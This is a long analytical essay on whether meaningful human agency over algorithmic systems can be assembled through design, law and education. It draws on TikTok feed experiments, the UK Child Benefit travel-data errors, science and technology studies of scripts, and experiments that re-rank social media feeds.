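# Whether human agency over algorithmic systems can be designed and institutionally supported

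## What the question means

Human agency over algorithmic systems is people's ability to reflect for themselves and then act, with some effect, on the software that ranks what they see, scores them or makes decisions about them. Scholars of media, law and computing disagree about whether people have this ability. Some hold that people have it only if engineers build the means for it into the technology, and laws, institutions and education support those means.

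In this debate, an algorithmic system is software that ranks, scores, recommends, decides or acts, together with the data, people and rules it depends on. The people and rules often matter as much as the code.

### A feed and a benefit

Someone who once lingered on a few sports betting videos on TikTok, the short-video app, may keep getting more of them even though he would rather avoid the subject. TikTok chooses the videos on its main screen, the "For You" page, based largely on behaviour such as how long a person watches. He can object by pressing and holding a video, or opening the Share menu, and choosing "Not Interested".

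Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested how well that option would work for him. They ran automated accounts that searched for a topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in the feed, watching only those on the topic. Betting came to fill 44.5 per cent of the feed, against 1.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. They then duplicated the viewing history of such accounts, so the copies differed only in what they did next. In a trial with cooking, copies that kept watching got 30.5 per cent cooking videos, copies that skipped them got 16 per cent, and copies that marked them "Not Interested" got 4.75 per cent, about what an account with no history would see.

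So the button works, at least while the user keeps pressing it. When accounts stopped pressing it and began watching the topic again, the topic came back in five of fifteen runs, meaning that these accounts received significantly more of it than twin accounts that had kept objecting. When the accounts had previously objected only by skipping, the topic came back in eleven of fifteen runs.

Watching is a poor sign of approval, so this does not necessarily show software following a change of mind. Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, pointed out that people may watch disturbing material without liking it, and that a user can withdraw a like but cannot "unwatch" a video. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that real people are also less persistent than the test accounts. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), more than 95 per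 cent of users on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, report fewer than one in a hundred of the videos they watch, and the platform showed 8 per cent of users a video that they had already reported.

The second situation concerns a mother in the United Kingdom who receives Child Benefit, a state payment worth £27.05 a week for a first child. The money stops, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays it, writes to ask whether she still lives in the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains how claimants were selected. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, matched HMRC's list of claimants against passenger details from airlines and told HMRC which of them seemed to have stayed abroad. Between August and October 2025 HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries from these matches, suspending each claimant's payment as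 soon as it opened the enquiry. Anyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

The passenger details record an intention to travel, so a person who cancels a trip can look like someone who left. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home over the land border appeared never to have returned. Some errors are harder to explain. GB News' *Thousands lose payments after being 'wrongly targeted' in major crackdown, Labour admits* quotes Tina Pearson, a childminder from East Yorkshire who had no passport and had not left the country in three years.

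Giving claimants a say does not mean that every claimant should win, since the exercise found some who were no longer entitled to the money. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee that of about 23,700 cases closed by late July 2026, some 9,300 claimants were ineligible and 14,400 eligible. In these cases, HMRC had cut off roughly three entitled people for every two who were not.

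The data match was only part of the cause. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll tax records for signs that a flagged person still worked in Britain, which removed 12 per cent of the matches before anyone lost a payment. At a workshop in May 2025, staff dropped that check from the start of the process. The National Audit Office found that HMRC expected to rely on temporary workers and thought the check too complicated for them.

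To have a say, the viewer needs a control that he can find and that has a lasting effect, and a way to learn how his behaviour has shaped the feed. The claimant needs a warning before the money stops, an explanation of what the records appear to show, and an official who can correct mistakes. She got some of this only after reporters had exposed the faulty travel data, as The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* recounts. In the autumn of 2025 HMRC began to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, and since March 2026 it has given claimants a month to reply before it suspends payments.

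### The parts of a system

Both situations depend on profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or preferences from data about their behaviour. TikTok's software infers an interest from seconds of viewing, and the Home Office match used passenger lists to infer that people lived abroad. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* (Pop Stefanija and Pierson, 2023) describes the usual procedure: an organisation collects traces of what people do, searches them for statistical patterns, builds a profile of each person and uses it to predict what that person will want or do next. The organisation treats a booking as evidence of a journey, or a long look as evidence of liking, without asking the person, who is often the only one who knows that the inference is wrong.

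The technological infrastructure is the set of layers a system runs on, including data, ranking models, protocols, the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and the screen. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is part of the screen layer, but its effect on the next 200 videos depends on layers the viewer never sees. Adding a button can therefore require quite different engineering from giving viewers influence over what they see.

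Societal structures are the laws, regulators, courts, unions, schools, associations and norms around a system. In the Child Benefit case, they include the Digital Economy Act, which gave HMRC a legal way to get the travel data. They also include the auditors, the parliamentary committee, and the claimant's right to ask for reconsideration or to appeal. These structures let the department act against the claimant, but they also gave her some means of responding.

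### Agency, autonomy, control and freedom

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own reflection and to make a difference by doing so. Writers on technology often use the word interchangeably with three others, and the two situations help distinguish them.

Autonomy is setting one's own ends. A viewer who decides that he wants no more betting in his life has set himself an end, whether or not his feed stops showing it. Control is the ability to make a thing behave as one wants. A person can have a lot of control but little autonomy if he skilfully steers a feed towards tastes he picked up from it. A person can also have agency with little control. A claimant who learns why HMRC flagged her, disputes the inference and gets her payment back has made a difference by acting on her own judgement, though she has no control over how records are matched.

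Finally, freedom means not being subject to another's will. Suppose TikTok's "Not Interested" button worked perfectly. The viewer would control his feed, but only for as long as the company chose, because it could weaken or remove the button without asking him. The claimant is in a similar position if the department restores her money but can stop it again at its own discretion.

In her 2025 article *A narrative syntax for meaningful human agency*, Pop Stefanija includes autonomy and control in her definition of the goal, meaningful human agency. She uses the phrase to mean agency over a system's inputs, outputs and effects that is based on understanding and changes what the system does. This requires more than giving users something to press, but it doesn't require every user to run the system.

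### Two views, and an argument between them

Leaving an algorithmic system does not change it, and the claimant can leave only by giving up money she is owed. One view is nevertheless that people already have all the agency they need, because they can click or leave. TikTok advises users who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". The experiment with the test accounts provides evidence for this view, since objecting cut the unwanted videos by more than four fifths. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how users try to shape their feeds, reports that some participants stopped using or uninstalled apps that had become monotonous. Another participant had to mark related posts "Not interested" several times to undo the influence of finishing one long video.

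The opposite view is that algorithmic systems now control people's lives whatever people do. Pop Stefanija and Pierson, borrowing from the sociologist Nick Couldry, describe this as "algorithmic power" having subsumed all agency. They think present systems come uncomfortably close to this through what scholars call algorithmic governmentality, which means steering people by predicting their behaviour and shaping their options in advance. But they follow the philosopher Michel Foucault in arguing that people can still question, refuse or disobey, because power over people works by acting on what they might do and so presupposes that they could do otherwise. The Child Benefit case supports this to a degree, since HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants and changed its procedure within weeks of the trouble becoming visible.

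The next argument falls between these views and draws heavily on science and technology studies, the field that examines how people make science and technology and how these in turn shape what people do. Researchers in this field tend to study a device together with its makers, its users and the rules around it.

1. What people can do depends on arrangements of people, devices and rules.
2. Present arrangements leave people mostly with as-if agency over algorithmic systems: activity such as clicking and scrolling that looks like choice but involves little reflection or control.
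3. Design can supply some of the conditions that are missing.
4. Design fails without support from laws, institutions and education.
5. People must also want to act.

*Conclusion: meaningful human agency over algorithmic systems can be assembled.*

The opening premise is that agency is not a possession. In *AI Shifting the Dynamics of Agency*, Korkman and St. Gray (2026) likewise find it too narrow to treat agency as something a person or machine "has". The same woman with the same abilities could do more about her suspended payment in December 2025 than in September, because a telephone line and a rule had changed. What a person can do also widens or narrows with the assumptions about users that designers build into devices, which the literature calls scripts.

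The premise that agency can be designed rests on what Pop Stefanija and Pierson call agency affordances, which are functions built into a system's infrastructure and shown on its screens so that people can exercise agency over it. One example would be a list of everything a platform has inferred about someone, with a way to correct each item. Pop Stefanija and Pierson want the law to require such functions, because otherwise users depend on the goodwill of companies. They also want schools and public bodies to teach people how these systems work, because even an accurate data file helps only the people who can read it.

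Even if design needs legal and social backing and people must want to act, the argument does not show that anyone can meet these requirements. Its conclusion also assumes that legislatures, schools and companies can create the backing and, harder still, the desire to act. The amount of evidence needed depends on how widely agency is supposed to be "assembled". One working arrangement would show that it can be assembled somewhere. A much larger claim, and the one that matters for policy, is that it can be assembled for most people who use a feed or depend on a benefit.

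### Where the argument comes from

Ana Pop Stefanija reached the conclusion herself, but she developed much of the work behind it with Jo Pierson, one of her doctoral supervisors. They presented an early version of that work at a conference in *How to be algorithmically governed like that* (Pop Stefanija and Pierson, 2021), which took up the question from the user's side. For the 2023 article, they had 47 master's students use the right of access in European data protection law to request their personal data from platforms such as Facebook, Spotify and TikTok, and keep diaries of what happened. The students' 159 demands fell under three headings: to see, to understand and to act. The list is suggestive, but unlike most people who dislike their feed, the students were taking a course that dealt with data and privacy, and the researchers helped them through the process.

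A further study, *Repairing what's not broken* (Pop Stefanija and Pierson, 2024), examines ways of getting non-experts to think critically about algorithmic systems. The full formulation is in Pop Stefanija's doctoral thesis, *Assemble with care* (2024), which proposes to assemble meaningful agency by "programming" it through technical infrastructures and "facilitating" it through societal structures.

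Pop Stefanija's 2025 article gives much more weight to the wish to act. She found in her studies that people often left their options unused, including their data rights, and concluded that many remedies fail because they assume people are willing to act. She borrowed a four-stage sequence from the semiotician A. J. Greimas, in which a person must want to act (or have to), know how, and be able to before acting. She reports that participants became more willing when they spent time with the data and inferences that platforms held about them. This suggests that the wish to act can be encouraged too, though these participants had a researcher with them.

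The same article warns about responsibilisation, the shifting of a risk onto individuals who lack the means to manage it. Pop Stefanija does not want people to have to reflect critically on every step they take online, and she distinguishes between giving them the conditions to act and forcing decisions on them without those conditions. HMRC's 14-page letter gave its recipients a great deal to do, although the department's initial assessment was that proving eligibility would be a small administrative burden.

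## The argument that agency depends on arrangements

Researchers developed the premise that what people can do depends on arrangements (the literature calls them "assemblages") by studying hotel keys, lamps and electricity meters rather than algorithms, years before anyone had a personalised feed. These objects are simple enough to show what each part contributes.

### Scripts, and what people do with them

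The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich introduced the idea of the script in a chapter of Bijker and Law's *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (1992). She argued that engineers who decide an object's features also guess who will use it and with what skills, tastes and motives, and that they build these guesses into the object. An Angolan hoe has two handles because its makers expected women to use it while carrying children on their backs.

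Most scripts are harder to read than that. Akrich followed a solar lighting kit, made up of a panel, a battery and a lamp, that a French government agency had commissioned for poorer countries. In Africa she found that the wires came in fixed lengths with non-standard plugs, so the kit was hard to fit into rooms of different sizes. Markets outside the capital did not stock the right lamps or batteries. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician and promised to visit twice a year. The designers had left out a separate switch for fear that people would use it to tamper with the circuit, and the switch on the lamp was usually out of reach.

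Each of these decisions made sense to the people who made it. They wanted a kit that would work under all circumstances, and they had to satisfy their customers, the donor agency and the government receiving the gift. But the resulting kit had room for "only a docile user", as Akrich puts it.

In a glossary in the same volume, Akrich and Latour note that users may go along with a script, try to get out of it, or negotiate a change in the device or in their own behaviour. Akrich's fieldwork has examples of all three.

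In the Ivory Coast, the electricity company wanted to run its lines over public land. To get power, a village had to replace its old system, in which elders allotted common land according to need, with fixed private and public plots. Villagers accepted this even though they lost some independence. They expected better teachers and a better health service to follow the electricity, and on the whole they found the package attractive.

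People in French Polynesia worked around the script built into their solar systems. A regulator cut off the current when the battery ran low, often while the owners were watching television, and the owners would telephone the electricians. The electricians grew tired of going out in the evenings and wired a fused circuit alongside the regulator, so owners could bypass the regulator and wait until morning for a repair.

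Others refused outright. In Abobo, a suburb of Abidjan with 66,854 subscribers, the share of electricity that the company billed fell from 93 to 87 per cent within a year. Akrich lists illicit connections, corrupt employees and a trade in meters as possible causes. One type of meter stopped counting if somebody tapped it.

The Polynesian case is the most relevant to the premise. The owners' annoyance had an effect because they could reach an electrician who had a fuse and a reason to fit it. Households with the African kit had no such ally because its contractor had ruled out local electricians.

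### The weighted hotel key

Bruno Latour's *Technology is Society Made Durable*, an essay in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991), describes an arrangement built piece by piece. A hotel manager wants guests to leave their room keys at the front desk when they go out. At first he only hands out the keys, and guests carry them off. He then asks guests aloud to leave them, and a few do. Next he puts up a polite sign, which persuades more guests but not those who forget or cannot read the language. Finally, an inventor attaches a heavy metal weight to each key. The key is now awkward to carry, and nearly everyone leaves it at the desk to be rid of it.

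Latour calls what the manager wants a programme and what the guests do instead an antiprogramme. Each addition counters a particular antiprogramme. If a guest broke the ring that joins the key to the weight, the inventor would have to solder it. The manager could even post a guard at every door to search people, but he would probably lose his guests, so he accepts losing a few keys.

The additions also change what the guests are doing. A guest who obeys the sign is doing the manager a courtesy, while one who hands in the weighted key is getting rid of a nuisance. Latour calls this change translation. The manager's position changes too, because he now depends on an inventor and a supply of metal weights to get his way.

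Latour writes that the guests "cannot do otherwise" and "don't even think about it". If agency means acting on one's own reflection, then the weight on the key adds to the manager's power but not to the guests' agency. It works by making their reflection unnecessary, and it would work just as well for a manager with worse intentions. An arrangement can therefore be highly effective at changing people's behaviour without giving them any more say.

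However, "cannot" is too strong. Keymolen (2018) points out in *Trust in the networked era* that guests can still walk out with the key and its weight. The manager still has to trust them, though he now puts part of his trust in the weight.

Keymolen then turns to the metal key's modern replacements. A plastic keycard is so cheap to replace that the hotel no longer needs to change guests' behaviour to get it back. In 2014 the Hilton chain invested 500 million dollars in a digital system with an app that lets guests choose a room, order extras and open the door with their phones. The app also makes it possible to collect a good deal of information about guests, over which they have little control. Guests are now exposed to whatever the hotel decides to do with their data, as the hotel was once exposed to their carelessness with the metal key, but they may notice only that the door opens more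 conveniently.

### Politics in concrete

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), an essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, makes the best-known case that such arrangements can be political. Its example is a set of low overpasses on the parkways of Long Island, near New York. In Akrich's summary, the builders chose the height to keep out buses, which Black residents used more than white residents did, and so kept the leisure areas beyond mostly white.

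The sociologist Bernward Joerges later objected that the law barred buses from those parkways anyway. His objection weakens the story as evidence of what the builders intended. It does less damage to the idea of an arrangement, because a bridge can keep out the same buses as a law and would still be there after a legislature repealed the law.

The Paris metro is an example of planned durability. Akrich, drawing on Latour's work, recounts that a radical city council at the end of the nineteenth century built the metro tunnels too narrow for ordinary trains. The council wanted to stop the private railway companies, which the right supported, from taking over the metro, whoever won later elections, and the narrow tunnels kept them out for seventy years.

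Winner also argued that certain technologies are inherently political, for instance inherently undemocratic. Akrich doubts this. Even the Ivorian electricity grid, which served the state's purposes well, could do so only once villagers became interested in the role it assigned them. The disagreement matters because if a technology's politics were fixed, redesigning it would accomplish little, and the only real choice would be whether to have it at all.

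### How much the premise has to claim

All these cases support a fairly weak claim, that what a person can do depends on the arrangement she is in. A much stronger claim, also in circulation, is that agency is nothing but an effect of the arrangement. Poechhacker (2024) comes close to it in *Democratic Algorithms* when he writes that the agency of algorithms is "an effect of the relational processes of social ordering". He is writing about software, but Bijker and Law describe a principle of generalised symmetry, under which researchers treat people and objects in the same terms, and anyone who applies it consistently will be tempted to say the same about people.

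I find nothing in the cases that requires this.

The Polynesian owners wanted to watch television and resented the regulator. The arrangement explains what they could do about it. A defender of the strong claim can reply that television itself had produced the wish. That may be true, but the same reply could be made about any wish, so no observation could count against it.

The argument about algorithmic systems needs only the weak claim. If people's options vary with the devices and rules around them, then changing the devices and rules can change the options, and the case for better design and better law need not assume more than that. The strong claim would make the argument harder to defend. If a person who deliberately retrains her feed and a person who scrolls half asleep were equally products of their surroundings, it would be hard to explain why anyone should prefer the first person's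 condition. The strong claim would also leave no independent role for wanting to act, which is a separate requirement in the argument.

The weak claim is worth stating because people forget it when they propose remedies, even though hardly anyone would deny it in the abstract. They forget it most when they try to remedy a bad system by informing its users better. The households Akrich studied, for example, needed a plug that fitted, which no leaflet could have given them.

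The German sociologist Werner Rammert uses the term "distributed agency" to describe shared agency without making the strong claim. An airliner, for instance, reaches its destination through the combined work of pilots, an autopilot and air traffic controllers. Rammert separates three levels of agency: bringing about a change, being able to act otherwise, and acting on intentions. The hotel weight can only bring about a change, while the guest is capable of all three. Pop Stefanija, who cites Rammert, likewise treats agency as relational without denying that people can resist.

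### Responsibility and reflection

Critics have long worried that treating people and things alike hides who is responsible, and Latour gives them some reason to. In an essay about a car that sounds an alarm until the driver buckles up, he asks whether the morality lies in the machine's electric currents or in those running down the driver's spine. The question helps explain how the belt gets fastened, but it is a poor guide to who is liable if the belt fails.

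In *Human–Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has long studied people working with machines, accepts that people and machines shape each other but denies that they do so in the same way. She wants to preserve the differences because people are accountable for machines. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley raised a related objection in *Epistemological Chicken* (1992). They argued that sociologists cannot ask a door-closer or a scallop what it is doing, so they have to rely on engineers and scientists to tell them. Treating things as actors would therefore return authority to the experts whose accounts sociologists were supposed to examine.

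In the Child Benefit case, the sentence "The data match stopped her payment" is true, but it leaves out the workshop in May 2025 at which staff dropped the payroll check. A defender of arrangements can answer that a full description would include the workshop, and that going through an arrangement part by part is a good way to find out who decided what. That is correct, but a description does not allocate blame. When the lighting kits failed, Akrich reports, the manufacturers said that people had misused them, while the users' representatives said that the manufacturers had misconceived them. Both sides could cite the same plugs as evidence. Settling such a dispute takes a contract, a law or at least a shared view of what manufacturers owe to users, and any answer to that question has to treat people differently from plugs.

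The British sociologist Margaret Archer objected on different grounds. In *Being Human* (2000) she argued that a sense of self grows out of a child's practical dealings with the physical world, before the child has language. If she is right, a self capable of reflection already exists before society provides roles and devices. She accused rival theories of "conflation", or reducing people to social structures or structures to people.

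Carrigan, in *Human agency beyond platform structuralism and platform voluntarism*, applies this idea to online platforms. A "platform structuralist" thinks that platforms shape their users. A "platform voluntarist" thinks that a platform is only a setting for action, whose incentives users can accept or ignore. Carrigan considers the structuralists' case overstated, because platforms steer people statistically. The effects may add up, but any single intervention is liable to be crude, and the user often never notices it. He also insists on considering the engineers, because people deliberately gave platforms their features, which bears on responsibility too.

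Archer's objection is a serious challenge to the strong claim but not to the weak one. A woman's reflection may be entirely her own and come before any arrangement, but what she has to reflect on often depends on arrangements. She cannot, for example, correct a travel record that nobody has shown her.

### When nobody writes the behaviour

A script is easy to picture in a plug. The idea less clearly suits software that learns from data, because engineers choose the data, a goal and a method but do not specify what the software will do in each case.

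Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is an extreme example. It learned from the people who talked to it and soon began posting obscene and inflammatory messages. Microsoft shut it down after a day. In *Talking to Bots* (2016), Gina Neff and Peter Nagy studied what people said about Tay and concluded that existing theories of agency could not account for its collapse. They proposed the term "symbiotic agency" for the agency that emerges between people and a technology as they interact, including what people imagine the technology can do.

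Tay still had a script, since letting strangers teach a chatbot assumes that they are reasonably well-meaning. Unlike with the lighting kit, people's response to the script became part of the device. "Symbiotic" may suggest too equal a partnership, however, because users had a large share in what Tay posted but no say in the decision to switch it off.

The same loop runs, less dramatically, through any personalised feed. A viewer who skips a video supplies data for choosing the next one, whereas the Polynesian electricians' fuse did not change the regulator. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, finds some room for human initiative between one calculation and the next, because algorithms and their surroundings act on each other. How much room there is depends on what counts as a response, and designers still choose that.

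### A broadcaster's duty of diversity

Poechhacker watched a team make such choices. From spring 2016 to summer 2017, he worked with a German public broadcaster that was building a new video-on-demand site with a recommender, the software that suggests what to watch next. He had a desk in the developers' office and was both a member of the team and its ethnographer.

German public broadcasters, unlike Netflix, have a constitutional duty to express the diversity of existing opinions "in the broadest and most complete way possible", as the Federal Constitutional Court held in 2007. The court also noted that the software in electronic programme guides could influence what people choose. Recommenders typically pick items similar to what a viewer already likes, and the team saw early on that this was hard to reconcile with the duty.

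The team also worried about losing its audience, especially the young, to YouTube and Netflix. The project leader, whom Poechhacker calls "Bob", described those companies as role models and their recommendations as textbook examples. "Alice", the developer in charge of the recommender, gave Poechhacker a paper on collaborative filtering. In this project, the technique used only records of what users had done on the site. The researchers who wrote the paper were leading a contest in which Netflix had asked outsiders to improve its predictions of how viewers would rate films. Their 2008 entry beat Netflix's own system by 9.46 per cent.

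That figure measures success at guessing what people will enjoy. The paper describes matching "consumers" with products to increase their satisfaction and loyalty. Poechhacker argues that a team that borrows the method also borrows this idea of the problem. Customer loyalty entered the broadcaster's project without any of its engineers having to write code about it. So the notion of a script does apply to software that learns, but the script is in the goal, the data and the test of success, and sometimes in another company's goal and test.

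The duty changed as the team tried to turn it into something a recommender could do. In conventional television, editors had looked after diversity when they put together one schedule for everyone, but a recommender makes a separate selection for each viewer. At one meeting Alice set out three possible aims. The software could recommend what a viewer would like most, under the heading "Exactly for you". It could surprise the viewer with "something different". Or it could recommend controversial topics. This last aim was the closest to political debate but the least developed, as Alice had neither an example nor a heading for it. "Something different" is easier to build, but it measures difference from one person's habits, so a viewer of cookery programmes could get many surprises without encountering an opposing opinion.

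The law also does not specify which kind of diversity to compute. Poechhacker distinguishes diversity in who owns the media, in what is on offer and in what people actually watch. Theories of democracy also imply different designs. A recommender based on the ideas of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought the better argument should win, would supply context so that viewers could weigh each position. One based on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who puts conflict at the centre of democracy, would select opposing positions and show where they differ. To implement "diversity", the engineers had to choose between such views, knowingly or not.

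However, the arrangement did not fully determine what the staff did. When colleagues discussed buying a ready-made system, Bob argued for continuing to develop expertise in recommendations specifically for public broadcasting. No court or regulator had told the broadcaster to worry about its recommender, and the constitutional duty mattered in the project because the people working on it brought it up.

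## The claim that users have only the appearance of agency

The German broadcaster's staff could argue about what its recommender should do, while viewers could only watch, skip or click. The argument's next premise is that most of what people in the viewers' position do on algorithmic systems is as-if agency, because they make choices all day with little reflection and little control over the result.

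### Clicking and acting

The idea draws on Nick Couldry's lecture *A necessary disenchantment* (2014), which criticises, among other myths about media, the "myth of big data", the belief that data techniques generate an entirely new kind of social knowledge. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Couldry reserves the word "agency" for longer processes in which people make sense of the world, act on reflection and can explain what they have done. He excludes "brute acts", such as clicking a button or liking a post. Pop Stefanija and Pierson adopt this definition in *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances*. They also attribute to Couldry the view that algorithmic power has subsumed all agency, but he describes that view in order to reject it.

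An observer cannot tell from the gesture alone whether an act is brute. A man who has thought about his gambling and presses "Not Interested" on a betting video makes the same movement as a man whose thumb slips. Reflection and control can also occur without each other. One user may think hard about his feed and fail to change it, while another changes his for days by absent-mindedly letting a video run to the end. The premise therefore contains two claims, that people seldom reflect on what they do in a feed and that they have little control over it, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

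The claim also fits some systems better than others. Pop Stefanija applies it chiefly to social media, recommenders and other personalised services. It fits less well the case of the mother whose Child Benefit stopped, because she had not used the system and so did not have even the appearance of a choice.

### How a profile can steer someone

Foucault's idea that power acts on what people might do helps explain how someone can steer a person who is choosing freely. A shopkeeper who puts sweets beside the till doesn't forbid or force any purchase, but he makes a tired parent more likely to buy them.

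Rouvroy and Berns (2013) extended this idea to data in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*. They divide what they call algorithmic governmentality into three stages, which overlap in practice.

1. **Behaviour becomes data.** Organisations store traces of purchases, journeys and searches by default, often before they know what they will use them for. Each trace loses its context.
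2. **Data become a profile.** Software looks for correlations without starting from an analyst's hypothesis, and the person usually cannot see what the organisation infers from them.
3. **The profile shapes the options.** The organisation anticipates what the person will do and adjusts his surroundings before he decides. Rouvroy and Berns mention airline tickets priced according to each customer's presumed willingness to pay. The customer is free to refuse the price, but the seller has already used a guess about his answer to set it.

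A law or a political speech addresses people who can understand it, dispute it and disobey, whereas steering people by their profiles does not require their understanding. Rouvroy and Berns argue that this steering makes disobedience less likely by changing people's environment, and keeps postponing the moment when they might have reflected and objected. But they deny that people are "totally under the grip" of such systems. They think the prediction that individuals will dissolve into their profiles is as mistaken as the marketing claim that personalisation puts the individual at the centre of everything.

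But their account of error goes too far. They argue that a wrong prediction cannot threaten an algorithmic system, because the system absorbs it as new data, and that in fraud prevention nobody will ever see false positives as misfires. When HMRC's data match cut off entitled claimants, auditors, reporters and members of Parliament all saw this as a failure. These people were part of the wider arrangement around the data match, and they could recognise mistakes that it had no means of detecting.

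### Actants and actors

Pop Stefanija restates the premise using terms from Greimas's theory of narrative. An actant carries out a programme and has a fixed function in it, while an actor controls its own programme. In Greimas's example, "John wants Peter to leave", the action originates with John, and Peter performs it. Pop Stefanija's parallel sentence, "YouTube wants me to continue watching viral propaganda videos", puts YouTube in John's position and the viewer in Peter's.

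She explains that "wants" is shorthand for how a system's design requests, encourages, discourages or refuses certain actions. Like the sentence "The data match stopped her payment", the word leaves out the people who made the decisions.

Pop Stefanija argues that a person turns from an actant into an actor by acquiring the will, knowledge and ability to act. She illustrates this with Salima, the heroine of Cory Doctorow's novella *Unauthorized Bread*, whose toaster and dishwasher stop working when the company that runs their software goes bankrupt. Salima finds instructions on a darknet forum, breaks the software locks and takes control of the appliances. Before that, she could press any button on the toaster, but the manufacturer had decided what each button would do.

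"Actant" and "actor" mean something different in actor-network theory, which Latour and Akrich helped to found. The theory borrowed heavily from Greimas, but Akrich and Latour's glossary defines an actant as whatever acts or shifts action, and an actor as an actant with a character of its own, usually a humanlike one. The weight on the hotel key is an actant because it affects what guests do. Unlike Akrich and Latour, Pop Stefanija calls a viewer an actant to mean that he lacks something.

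Her terms describe a position clearly, but they don't show how many people are in it. A viewer could just as well say, "I want TikTok to stop showing me betting", and if he kept pressing "Not Interested", it mostly would. Finding out which description better fits ordinary use of a feed requires looking at what users do.

### Taking the ranking away

If ranked feeds steer people, removing the ranking should change how they behave. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this during the 2020 American presidential election in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, a collaboration with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed.

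Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time a day on the platform than those with the ranked feed. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that the ranked-feed group spent 73 per cent more time a day than the average monthly user, and the chronological-feed group 37 per cent more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that participants spent some of the time saved elsewhere, with use of TikTok up by 36 per cent and use of YouTube by 20 per cent.

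The content changed too. On Facebook, political posts rose by 15.2 per cent and uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. Posts from untrustworthy sources, which had made up 2.6 per cent of the feed, rose by 68.8 per cent. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in people's polarisation, political knowledge or other main attitudes. In a separate experiment from the same project, researchers cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, again with no measurable effect on attitudes.

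The drop in time spent on Facebook can be read as evidence of as-if agency, because these people had not resolved to use it less and did so only after somebody reordered their posts. It can also be read as evidence of judgement, since people also spend less time in a restaurant when the cooking gets worse. The results on attitudes are harder to reconcile with the as-if view, at least in the version that says feeds determine who people become.

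They do not settle the matter, though. Three months may be too short, and many participants had used the platforms for years. Users with chronological feeds still saw posts passed on by friends whose own feeds were ranked. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, so the feed used for comparison differed somewhat from the usual one.

### Turning the ranking on

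All the participants in the 2020 experiments had already been using a ranked feed, so the experiments could show only the effects of removing it. X, formerly Twitter, allowed researchers to test both adding and removing a ranked feed, because some of its users had already chosen a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test without the company's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to a ranked or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

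Turning the ranking off reduced engagement slightly, by an amount that could have been due to chance, and did not change political attitudes. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, however, turning the ranking on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and shifted opinion on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other side.

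Posts from news organisations appeared 58 per cent less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, while posts from political activists appeared 27 per cent more often and conservative posts about 20 per cent more often. Users then began to follow some of the accounts they saw in the ranked feed. Among those switched to it, 11.7 per cent followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In the other half of the experiment, people who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why turning a ranking off seems to have so little effect.

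This is probably the best evidence for the premise. Ranking continues to affect a user after he turns it off if he chose many of the accounts he follows while software was deciding which accounts he saw. His chronological feed still looks like his own selection, because it consists of accounts he chose to follow. The people the ranking influenced also seem to have been among the more independent users, since they had chosen a chronological feed when it was not X's default.

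The evidence has limits. The attitude results come from about 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the figures on whom they followed come from 556 of them. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently to a ranked one, perhaps because they care more about control, which could explain part of the asymmetry. Following an account is also a more deliberate choice than lingering on a video. People have always discovered writers through newspapers and friends, and a reader who comes to like a columnist her brother recommended still has her agency. If following an account that a feed suggested is any different, it is because she knows who recommended the columnist and can guess why.

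### Changing the order without telling anyone

Other experimenters altered the ranking without removing it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 for a ten-day study. After three days of ordinary use, a browser extension began rearranging some participants' feeds. One group saw 91 per cent fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes than its control group, and another saw 23 per cent more.

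Feelings towards the other party warmed by 2.1 degrees in the first group and cooled by 2.5 in the second, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer such posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. Time spent on X did not change significantly. When asked whether the extension had affected their experience, 74.2 per cent of participants said they had noticed nothing.

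That last figure bears directly on reflection, because most participants could not have named the reason their feelings about millions of fellow citizens had shifted. The shift was only two degrees, however, and the statistical margin for the warming effect runs from almost nothing to about four.

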